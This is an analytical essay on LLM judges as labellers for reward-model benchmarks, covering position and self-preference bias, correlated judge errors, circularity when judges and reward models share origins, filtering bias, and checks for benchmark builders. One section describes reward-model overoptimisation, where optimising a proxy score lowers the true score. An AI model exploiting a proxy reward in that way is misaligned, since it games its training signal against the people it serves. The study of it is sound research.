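A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested for this with pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. This is a hard test, since a person might also find neither answer better. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

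Newer LLM judges still show position bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on RewardBench pairs, and all of them favoured the answer labelled A even though the prompt warned against it. Cao and colleagues left two of their 21 judges out of one analysis because their bias was so severe. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, also found order effects among its judges.

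Showing each pair once in random order is an easy way to keep a judge's position bias from favouring any reward model. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs in either order and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 30%. With random ordering, it is right by chance on half of that 30%, so 85% of its labels are correct. The errors don't depend on the content of the answers, so they only shrink the gaps between reward models.

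If the benchmark's developers instead run the judge on each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where its choice changes, all remaining labels are right but 30% of the pairs are gone. The dropped pairs are probably the closest ones, so the benchmark becomes easier, as HelpSteer2 did when its developers removed contested pairs. Running both orders is still worth the extra judge calls, because it shows how often the judge's choice depends on the order. Developers could publish that figure and keep the inconsistent pairs, marked as undecided.

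### Length, style and priorities

Randomising the order of answers does not correct an LLM judge's preference for certain kinds of answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. Such crude padding probably misleads few current judges.

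Judges weigh real qualities differently, and this is the harder problem. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges all found the same home workout plan more specific but split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

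The researchers then estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's verdicts. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges, even between models from the same company. One version of Gemma weighted instruction-following above correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness. Benchmark makers who choose a judge for its price are therefore also choosing how these attributes are weighted, probably without knowing the weights.

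When Cao and colleagues left the attribute judgments alone and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Part of the gap between LLM labels and reference labels therefore comes from how judges weigh the attributes, which a developer can specify and adjust. New weights can't correct the part that comes from judges getting facts wrong. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on which answer had the more correct final result, far below the 86% average.

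### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how LLM judges perform on questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked six models' answers to all 200 questions as correct or incorrect. LLM judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the experts, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly when asked directly.

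| Solution included in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by an expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged responses well only when it could answer the question itself. Having it solve the question first, as the Arena-Hard prompt does, helped only when its solution was right. When its solution was wrong, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though both figures have large uncertainty. Giving it an expert's solution instead recovered most of the lost agreement. With an expert's solution, even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged better than GPT-4o did without one.

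The solution given to a judge has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. When judges graded single answers, they agreed with experts nearly as well using human-checked GPT-4o solutions (kappa 0.61) as using human-written ones (0.69). With deliberately wrong solutions, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no solution. Using unchecked solutions is risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions supplied with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

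This fix works for questions with a definite answer. The researchers had asked for such questions but still excluded the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. In the earlier example about ibuprofen, an expert's solution would show the judge that the drugs interact, but not how much a wrong date should count against an otherwise helpful answer.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used correctness labels in *JudgeBench* to look for the same weakness without human annotators. They took difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They then built 350 pairs by matching a right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they have a similar style and a judge can't favor one model over another. The judge sees each pair in both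 orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 80.9% at its highest setting. Five scalar reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Tan and colleagues' description of GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing is too harsh, given their scoring rule. A judge that tossed a coin separately for each order of the two answers would be right both times, and so get credit, on only 25% of pairs. One that always picked the first answer would score zero. A score near 50% can therefore reflect some ability combined with a lot of position bias.

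A model's accuracy at judging pairs closely tracked its accuracy at solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. On coding, however, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. PPE shows the same weakness. Claude 3.5 picked the working program in just 54% of pairs, while one small scalar reward model did so in 74%. For code, test results are a better reference than a judge's labels.

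These scores are from early 2025. Current models can solve much harder problems, so they should also judge such pairs much better, and JudgeBench's questions may no longer expose their limits. The weakness presumably remains on harder questions. A benchmark's makers can check for it by having the judge answer a sample of the prompts and comparing its answers with verified ones.

### How many votes a panel is worth

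A majority vote corrects the faults of individual judges best when the judges err independently. LLM judges do not err independently, which limits how much a panel of them can help. Kohli measured how far their errors are from independent.

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. For each pair of models, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

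The number of effective votes follows from the variance of an average. The average of k independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/k. If the votes have an average correlation φ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to about two, and no number of judges with the same average correlation could exceed about 2.6 (1/0.391). By the same measure, ten human labels per item were equivalent to 5.8 votes.

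A panel of nine LLM judges reached 72% accuracy by majority vote, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine gave the same label, it differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so not every difference is clearly a mistake by the models. But ambiguity explains little of the result, because the judges' errors were still strongly correlated among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

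Choosing judges from different companies was of limited help. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the nine judges together were worth only 1.99 independent votes. The panel was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. A panel is still useful because finding the best judge requires correct labels, and a panel protects against picking a bad one. But it adds much less certainty than nine independent votes would. *LLMAdBench* found the same limit in a matter of taste, where a majority vote of eight LLM judges predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences.

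Correlated errors also make it less effective to keep only the items on which two judges agree. If two judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. With an error correlation of 0.44, the average Kohli found on RewardBench, 5.5% will be wrong. Agreement between two LLMs is still useful evidence, but the remaining errors are mostly ones that other LLMs are likely to make too.

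### The case for LLM judges

The best argument for LLM judges is scale. Cao and colleagues collected 182.7 million attribute judgments for one study. If each took a minute, one person would need about 1,500 working years to make them. A judge can also relabel a benchmark overnight when the developer's guidelines change, whereas Nvidia would have to hire and train its annotators again. A judge can even label prompts on subjects for which no suitable annotator is available, although its agreement with people on common subjects is weak evidence that those labels are right.

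LLM judges are also more consistent than people in some respects. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 picked the same answer 97% of the time, excluding ties, whether it compared two answers directly or scored each separately. By contrast, the business experts in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues changed most of their scores within three months. Consistency makes a benchmark repeatable, but it also preserves any bias the judge has. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that companies may retrain or withdraw their models at any time, which could end this consistency, so a benchmark should store its labels instead of generating new ones for each test.

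The claim that LLM judges detect errors that lay annotators miss is plausible for questions the judge can solve. In 2024, Claude 3.5 already identified the correct mathematics answer in 86% of pairs, while many chat users could not check such answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people missed most of the trained model's errors even when they had the source text.

Direct comparisons of human and LLM labels are rarer. When annotators in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked an error, but others may have been persuaded by a fluent argument, and the study didn't include misleading arguments as a control. A cleaner test would have crowd workers label JudgeBench's 350 pairs under their usual time limits and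 compare their accuracy with that of a current LLM judge.

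## Circularity when LLM labels test LLM-based reward models

If an LLM judge makes the same mistakes as a reward model, its labels can reverse the ranking of reward models. Shared mistakes are likely when the two have a common origin, for example when one was trained on the other's labels. A judge that helps decide which pairs to include can also bias a benchmark, even if all the final labels are correct.

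### Routes from the judge to the test

A judge's errors can reach a test in five ways:

- The judge takes its own test. If its verdicts are reproducible, it scores 100% whatever its true accuracy.
- The test includes a model from the judge's family, such as a smaller version with similar training data.
- A reward model under test learned from the judge's labels.
- The judge filters the pairs. People may confirm every label, but pairs that the judge got wrong have dropped out.
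- Annotators consult an LLM, and its verdicts enter the benchmark as human labels.

A high score is weak evidence that a reward model is accurate if the model learned from the same judge that labeled the test set. Suppose the judge labels 85% of a set of new pairs correctly, and the reward model agrees with the judge on 92% of the set. On the other 8%, the reward model may be correcting the judge's mistakes or making its own, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 93%.

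Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is a related problem. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, and they had too little data to determine whether the models favour their own answers. Self-preference introduces errors into the labels, and the evaluation becomes circular if the reward model under test favours the same answers.

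### The Chat-Hard audit

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues describe what looks like a clear case of this circularity. Their best reward model, trained on human labels, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, just ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8%. On Chat-Hard, the section with trick questions, it scored 85.7% and Skywork's model scored 91.4%. Wang and colleagues split Chat-Hard into its six subsets and sorted them by who, in their account, had supplied the labels. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of pairs, using the subset sizes published by Lambert and colleagues.

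| Subset | Labels, according to the audit | Pairs | Nvidia model | Skywork model | Skywork's lead in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | Human | 100 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Human | 134 | 88.8% | 89.6% | 1 |
| LLMBar Manual | Human | 46 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 1 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 9 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 4 |

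Skywork's model leads by 26 pairs, 23 of which are in the three subsets attributed to GPT-4. Its training data included OffsetBias, a dataset that GPT-4 helped judge. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested that the model had learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, and that the two models were about equal without this advantage.

However, GPT-4 did not label two of those three subsets. Five of the six subsets come from LLMBar, a benchmark for testing LLM judges introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). For GPTInst, GPT-4 rewrote an instruction into a similar but different one, and ChatGPT answered the new version. That answer is polished but off-topic, so it is the rejected one. For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect answer to the original instruction. GPT-4 supplied text, but the researchers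 examined every pair by hand and changed or dropped those without an objectively better answer. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels.

GPT-4's results confirm this. With a plain prompt, it picked the right answer in only 76.6% of pairs in each of the two subsets. If its verdicts had been the labels, it would have scored close to 100%.

Only MT-Bench Hard remains, and its labels do come from GPT-4's ratings. Skywork leads there by four pairs out of 37. Even if the two models disagreed only on those four pairs, one model or the other would win all four by chance one time in eight.

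*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the other two gaps. Its 8,504 pairs were designed to train judges to resist attractive wrong answers. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 rewrote an instruction and then answered the new version, a method adapted from GPTInst. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 wrote answers with deliberate errors, which is close to the method behind GPTOut. A reward model trained on these pairs has therefore been trained on examples similar to those in GPTInst and GPTOut, the two subsets on which Skywork's model did so well.

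Such practice may help less on Neighbor, even though the rejected answers there are also off-topic, because Neighbor's instructions come from existing datasets. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's rewrites, by contrast, follow consistent patterns, often replacing a phrase with a related one. A reward model could learn to spot such substitutions. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing OffsetBias from Skywork's training data.

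Test prompts had also leaked into the first version of that data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 673 RewardBench prompts shared a long run of words with it. However, Skywork's models scored higher after the developers removed the contaminated pairs and retrained the models, so the leak probably explains little.

The audit shows that a reward model's score can depend heavily on how a subset was built. But it can't isolate the effect of the labels, because it compares only two models, which differ in size, base model and much of their training data.

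### Swapping the judge

A cleaner experiment is to train otherwise identical models on material from different LLMs and have each LLM judge the results. Li, Sun and colleagues did this with chatbots in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two small models on each set of answers and had the three LLMs compare the resulting "student" chatbots.

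Let W_ii be the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and W_ij the win rate that judge j gives the same student. With W̄_i as the average of the two, the leakage score for a pair of judges is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges read the same answers, so differences in the students' quality cancel out. The averages over two sets of test questions were:

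| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The 23.6% in the first row is a large effect. In the symmetrical case, it means a student wins about 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge. But the score can't show which judge is biased. When two students compete and there are no ties, one student's gain is the other's loss, so both terms of the formula measure the same disagreement between the judges. Bias in Gemini alone could explain the first two rows.

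The last row shows a problem with using one LLM's labels to check another's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies, yet they gave each student nearly the same win rate. This could mean that neither favours its own student or that both favour the same features, and the score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Li and colleagues distinguish three relations between teacher and judge: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. They report that the bias grows as the two become more closely related and as the teacher writes a larger share of the student's training data. The smallest students showed the most bias. They suggest that small models mainly pick up recurring features, such as formatting. Many scalar reward models are small too, but they learn from verdicts instead of imitating answers, so the figures may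 not apply to them.

### Reward models trained on one rater's labels

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly because it trained reward models. Three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two doctoral students each rated 2,000 ideas for research projects. The researchers then trained one reward model per rater, all from the same base model, and tested each on all five raters' labels for new requests.

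| Labels used for the test | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on student 1 | Trained on student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77.4%** | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | **91.9%** | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | **91.7%** | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Student 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | **76.6%** | 74.7% |
| Student 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | **80.0%** |

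On each rater's labels, the reward model trained on that rater's labels scores highest. The Haiku-trained model beats the Terra-trained model by 9.0 points on Haiku's labels, and the Gemini-trained model beats it by 8.4 points on Gemini's. Gu and colleagues highlight these two gaps, both of which involve the Terra-trained model. But the Gemini-trained and Haiku-trained models score within about a point of each other on both Gemini's and Haiku's labels, although Google and Anthropic developed the two LLMs separately. On Terra's labels, all three LLM-trained models score within 1.4 points of each other.

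The larger divide is between LLMs and people. The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings beats the one trained on student 1's ratings by 19 points when tested on Haiku's labels, but loses by 16 when tested on student 1's labels. A benchmark labelled by Haiku would therefore strongly favour a reward model trained on Gemini's ratings, even though Gemini and Haiku belong to different LLM families. For these ideas, the Haiku-trained model predicts student 2's preferences slightly worse than a coin toss.

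Some of this divide may come from the design. Only the LLM-trained models saw a literature review with each request. The LLMs also scored ideas from 0 to 700, while the students had five options, so the labels differ in precision and in which pairs count as ties. Two students are also a tiny sample. But differences in precision can't easily explain why the order reverses when the labels change. Each student's reward model also predicted the other student's labels far better than any LLM-trained model did.

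The bias carries over to systems trained with these reward models. Gu and colleagues used each LLM's reward model to train a separate idea generator, then had the three LLMs compare the generators' ideas. The LLMs chose the idea from their own generator in 128 of 180 comparisons (71%). A developer who uses one LLM for both the training labels and the final evaluation should therefore expect the evaluation to favor the trained system.

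### How filtering can favour the judge's errors

Benchmark makers usually guard against circularity by having humans check the LLM's labels. These checks remove wrong labels, but discarding every pair on which the human and the LLM judge disagree leaves a biased sample.

Suppose an LLM judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 850 right. A human who is never wrong checks the labels, and the benchmark keeps the 850 pairs on which the two agree. Reward model A makes 100 mistakes, spread evenly across the 1,000 pairs. Reward model B makes 140, of which 100 are on pairs the judge also got wrong.

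| | All 1,000 pairs | 850 kept pairs | 150 discarded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 86% | 95.3% | 33.3% |

The worse model wins by more than five points even though every label in the finished benchmark is correct. The distortion comes from the missing pairs, rather than from wrong labels as with the shared errors discussed earlier. The missing pairs are exactly those on which model B's resemblance to the judge would have lowered its score. Keeping all 1,000 pairs with the human's labels would restore the correct ranking.

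Filtering with an LLM judge can also put models related to the judge at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues wanted difficult pairs, so they removed candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. This disadvantages models that make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

LegalRewardBench keeps a pair only if a law student's verdict matches the LLM judge's. Annotators with legal training wrote criteria for each task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers against them. Huang and colleagues then selected pairs with a clear gap between the scores for the students to verify. In their reliability check, people agreed with the automatic labels about 80% of the time when ties counted. If that rate also applied to the main verification, it removed roughly one pair in five.

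The results are evidence against a large family advantage for Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not among the models tested, and Gemini 3 Flash came fourth, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.5. A smaller advantage could still have lifted Gemini 3 Flash from a lower place. The benchmark includes a control for this, because simple rules rather than an LLM scored the answers in 182 of the 1,331 pairs. One such rule compares a predicted prison sentence with the real one. If Gemini models did relatively worse on these pairs than on the rest, the judge would be a likely reason, although the tasks differ as well.

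Huang and colleagues tested for self-preference using pairs in which the reward model under test had written one of the answers. They compared how often the model chose its own answer with how often that answer was preferred in the reference labels. In every comparison they list, the model's rate was lower. They conclude that self-preference is not a major source of noise.

This measure tends to be negative for strong models even if they have some self-preference. Suppose a model's own answer is better in 80% of its pairs, and the model judges 85% of pairs correctly whoever wrote the answers. It then picks its own answer in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of pairs, so ordinary mistakes alone give a "self-bias" of −9 points. If the model instead wrongly rejects its own answer in 10% of the pairs where that answer is better, but wrongly picks it in 25% of those where it is worse, it has real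 self-preference. The measure is still −3 points. Comparing the two error rates would be more informative, ideally against other models' error rates on the same pairs. The analysis also concerns only who wrote the answers, so it doesn't test whether the labels favour reward models that resemble Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A ranking led by the judge's relative

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) faces the problem more directly. It tests reward models on long research reports written by AI agents. Each of its 331 items has two to four reports on the same question, and the labels come from two older benchmarks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each question, weighted them and scored the reports. In the other, people designed the criteria and OpenAI's o3-mini marked which ones a report met.

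Three annotators who had or were studying for doctorates then ranked the reports in each item. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers discarded items on which the annotators reached no consensus and items where the human assessment completely contradicted the LLM's.

Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor o3-mini was among the 19 models tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was, and it came first overall. The table shows the five highest-scoring models on two-report items.

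| Model | Two reports | Best of three reports | Overall | Known link to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 71.3% | Scored some items at an early stage |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 87.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Kimi K2 Thinking helped to filter items |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 78.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored items |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 77.8% | None |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 80.6% | 83.3% | 77.8% | None |

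Liu and colleagues defend the benchmark on three grounds. They say that only GPT-4.1 overlaps with the labelling process, and only in part, and that people verified all the labels. They also say that scalar reward models, which in their view share no architecture or training data with the judges, rank consistently across the different kinds of item.

The claim about overlap is true of individual models but not of model families. The three models with a family link to the labels rank highest on two-report items, but this could easily be a coincidence, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is only one item ahead of Qwen3 Instruct. The pattern disappears on three-report items, where GPT-4.1 is far behind both Qwen3 models. If the link were a strong advantage, it should help there too, unless GPT-4.1 has a separate difficulty comparing three long texts.

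Human verification protects well against careless scoring but less well against bias in the criteria, because the annotators had to base their comparisons strictly on those same criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the criteria for half of the source material. The criteria matter a great deal, since Liu and colleagues attributed 63.5% of the 52 wrong LLM-judge verdicts they examined to judges weighing something else. In one case, the report labelled better explained why small models learn better by imitating large ones. Three judges chose its rival, which had newer sources and concrete results, and a reader without the criteria might well have agreed with them.

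The scalar models' consistent order is some evidence of how they compare with one another, but it doesn't show that the labels are fair between scalar models and LLMs, which is the benchmark's main comparison. The best scalar model scored 63.8% overall, about 15 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Qwen3 models, which have no known link to the labels, beat the best scalar model by almost as much, so family favouritism can't explain the whole gap. But LLMs from different families may share preferences about research reports, as Haiku and Gemini did about research ideas.

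The ranking therefore can't prove that Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best judge of research reports. It leads the two Qwen3 models by about one point, which is well within sampling error for 331 items, and circularity could also explain a lead of that size. Separate results for the items that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored and those that o3-mini scored would help test for circularity. If Gemini 2.5 Flash led only on the items that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored, the likely explanation would be that the two models belong to the same family.

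### LLM verdicts in human labels

Human labels don't remove circularity if the labellers ask a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of crowd workers used an LLM when asked to summarise medical abstracts. In a follow-up on another platform, the figure was about 30%, and asking workers not to use LLMs while making it harder to copy text roughly halved it. Both studies concern writing, which researchers can examine for signs of an LLM. Preference labelling usually records only which answer a worker chose, so nobody knows how common the practice is there. Chatbots have become much more capable and popular since 2023, so a lower rate today seems unlikely unless platforms prevent LLM use.

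Even if annotators copy an LLM's verdicts on a modest share of pairs, the ranking of reward models could change. Suppose human labels are right 80% of the time, the LLM is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. One reward model reproduces the LLM's verdicts exactly, while another is right 90% of the time and makes errors independent of both. The better model agrees with 74% of purely human labels, compared with 71% for the LLM's copy. If annotators copy the LLM's verdict on 30% of pairs, agreement becomes 75% for the better model and 80% for the copy. The ranking reverses once annotators copy about 12% of verdicts.

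Copying also raises inter-annotator agreement, because two people who consult the same LLM give the same label. High agreement is then a symptom of copying. LegalRewardBench discloses a milder version of this problem. For writing tasks, the law students could read Gemini's reasons for its scores. For tasks with shorter answers, they could use an LLM to analyse a long question but not the candidate answers. In the reliability check, the students agreed with one another on 96% of writing pairs and on 65 to 76% of pairs in the other four categories. They also agreed with the automatic labels most often on writing. One would expect open-ended writing to produce less agreement, so Gemini's reasons may have raised it, but the small samples or the larger number of writing criteria could also explain the result.

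For HelpSteer3, Nvidia banned LLMs and required a short written reason for each choice. This is a reasonable precaution, and reviewers can at least check the written reasons for copied text.

### Gold reward models

Some researchers create circularity on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Collecting human labels at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

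The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies and more training labels delayed or softened the decline.

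Using the gold model as the reference is legitimate here because the experiment tests how well the proxy imitates it. The gold model defines what counts as good, so any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error. The results don't show how well either model represents people's preferences. They may also understate the danger in practice, because if both models favour long answers, padding raises both scores and counts as an improvement.

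*TIGER* contains a small experiment of the same kind. Its idea generators learned from a reward model's score minus penalties for weaknesses such as poor feasibility, as assessed by a separate LLM. When Gu and colleagues left out the quality penalties, Terra preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons, even though the reward model had learned from Terra's own ratings. So Terra's judgments could reveal that optimising for an imitation of its preferences had gone wrong. This result doesn't show whether the doctoral students would have agreed with Terra.

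### Checks for benchmark builders

The simplest precaution is to keep the LLMs used to build a benchmark and the reward models it tests in separate model families. A builder can list every LLM that wrote answers, drafted criteria, or scored or filtered pairs, and then mark the tested reward models related to any of them. The list has to include LLMs with minor roles, since a filter like Kimi K2 Thinking is easy to forget. It should also include the LLMs whose labels trained each reward model, where these are known. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so this check will miss some links.

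Relabeling the pairs with a second LLM family can reveal some of the remaining circularity if the gap between two reward models changes with the labels. In *TIGER*, the Haiku-trained model leads the Terra-trained one by 9.0 points on Haiku's labels and trails it by 0.5 on Terra's, a swing of 9.6 points when computed before rounding. The swing is only 1.7 points between the Haiku-trained and Gemini-trained models, but 42 between the Haiku-trained model and the one trained on student 1. A large swing is good evidence of circularity, but a small one may only mean that the two LLMs have the same preferences.

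Builders who filter pairs should publish the discarded ones with both the human's and the judge's verdicts. They can then score the reward models on those pairs using the human labels. In the example above, model B's 33% accuracy on the discarded pairs would have shown that it resembles the judge. In real data, the discarded pairs also include some where the human was wrong or the answers were equally good, so a second person should check them before anyone draws conclusions.

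The strongest check is a subset that people label without seeing the LLM's verdict, its reasons or any criteria it wrote. To compare two reward models, people only have to label the pairs on which the models disagree, because the other pairs affect both scores equally. If two models disagree on 160 of 1,000 pairs and people side with one of them on 100, that model leads by 40 pairs, or four percentage points, the same lead it would have if people had labelled all 1,000.

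## Which reference predicts the behaviour of the trained model

Developers want a reward model that will produce a better chatbot. Fresh human labels can show which of two reward models agrees better with people, but not whether that model will produce the better chatbot. A more practical test of a reference is to train a chatbot with each of several reward models and check whether those that score well against the reference produce the better chatbots.

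Someone still has to judge the trained systems, so the test doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference. If chat users are the judges, a reference made of user votes has an advantage. LLM judges and answer keys have the same advantage when they are also used to evaluate the trained systems.

### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues ran this test for PPE. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The copies differed only in which reward model picked their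 training pairs.

For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared these copies and three unaltered Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into Arena scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The last column below gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's correctness labels.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the chatbot | Accuracy on correctness labels |
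|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 60% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (original chatbot) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 61% |

The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. The best and worst copies differ by 44 points, so on the usual Arena scale the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst.

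The correctness labels come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models answered up to 500 questions from each test, 32 times per question. The researchers mostly dropped questions that a model almost always got right or wrong, which left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers. All the answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't identify correct answers by recognising the style of a stronger model.

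Accuracy on user votes predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Correctness labels predicted the scores less well, with mathematics the most useful of the five subjects. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. For example, Skywork's Gemma model was among the best on RewardBench, but the chatbot did no better after being trained with it.

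How the researchers used the votes also mattered. A reward model's score for ranking the 20 chatbots in PPE from best to worst had almost no relation to the outcome. Its accuracy on single pairs predicted the outcome much better, especially its accuracy in the categories where it was weakest. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any weak area, so a good average can hide a serious problem.

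### How much the Arena result proves

Nine reward models are too few to rank the references with confidence. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The rounded figures in the table give a correlation of 0.60 for the correctness labels, which is well inside that interval and falls to 0.33 without Athene 70B. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category on the same nine models, so luck probably inflated the best correlations somewhat.

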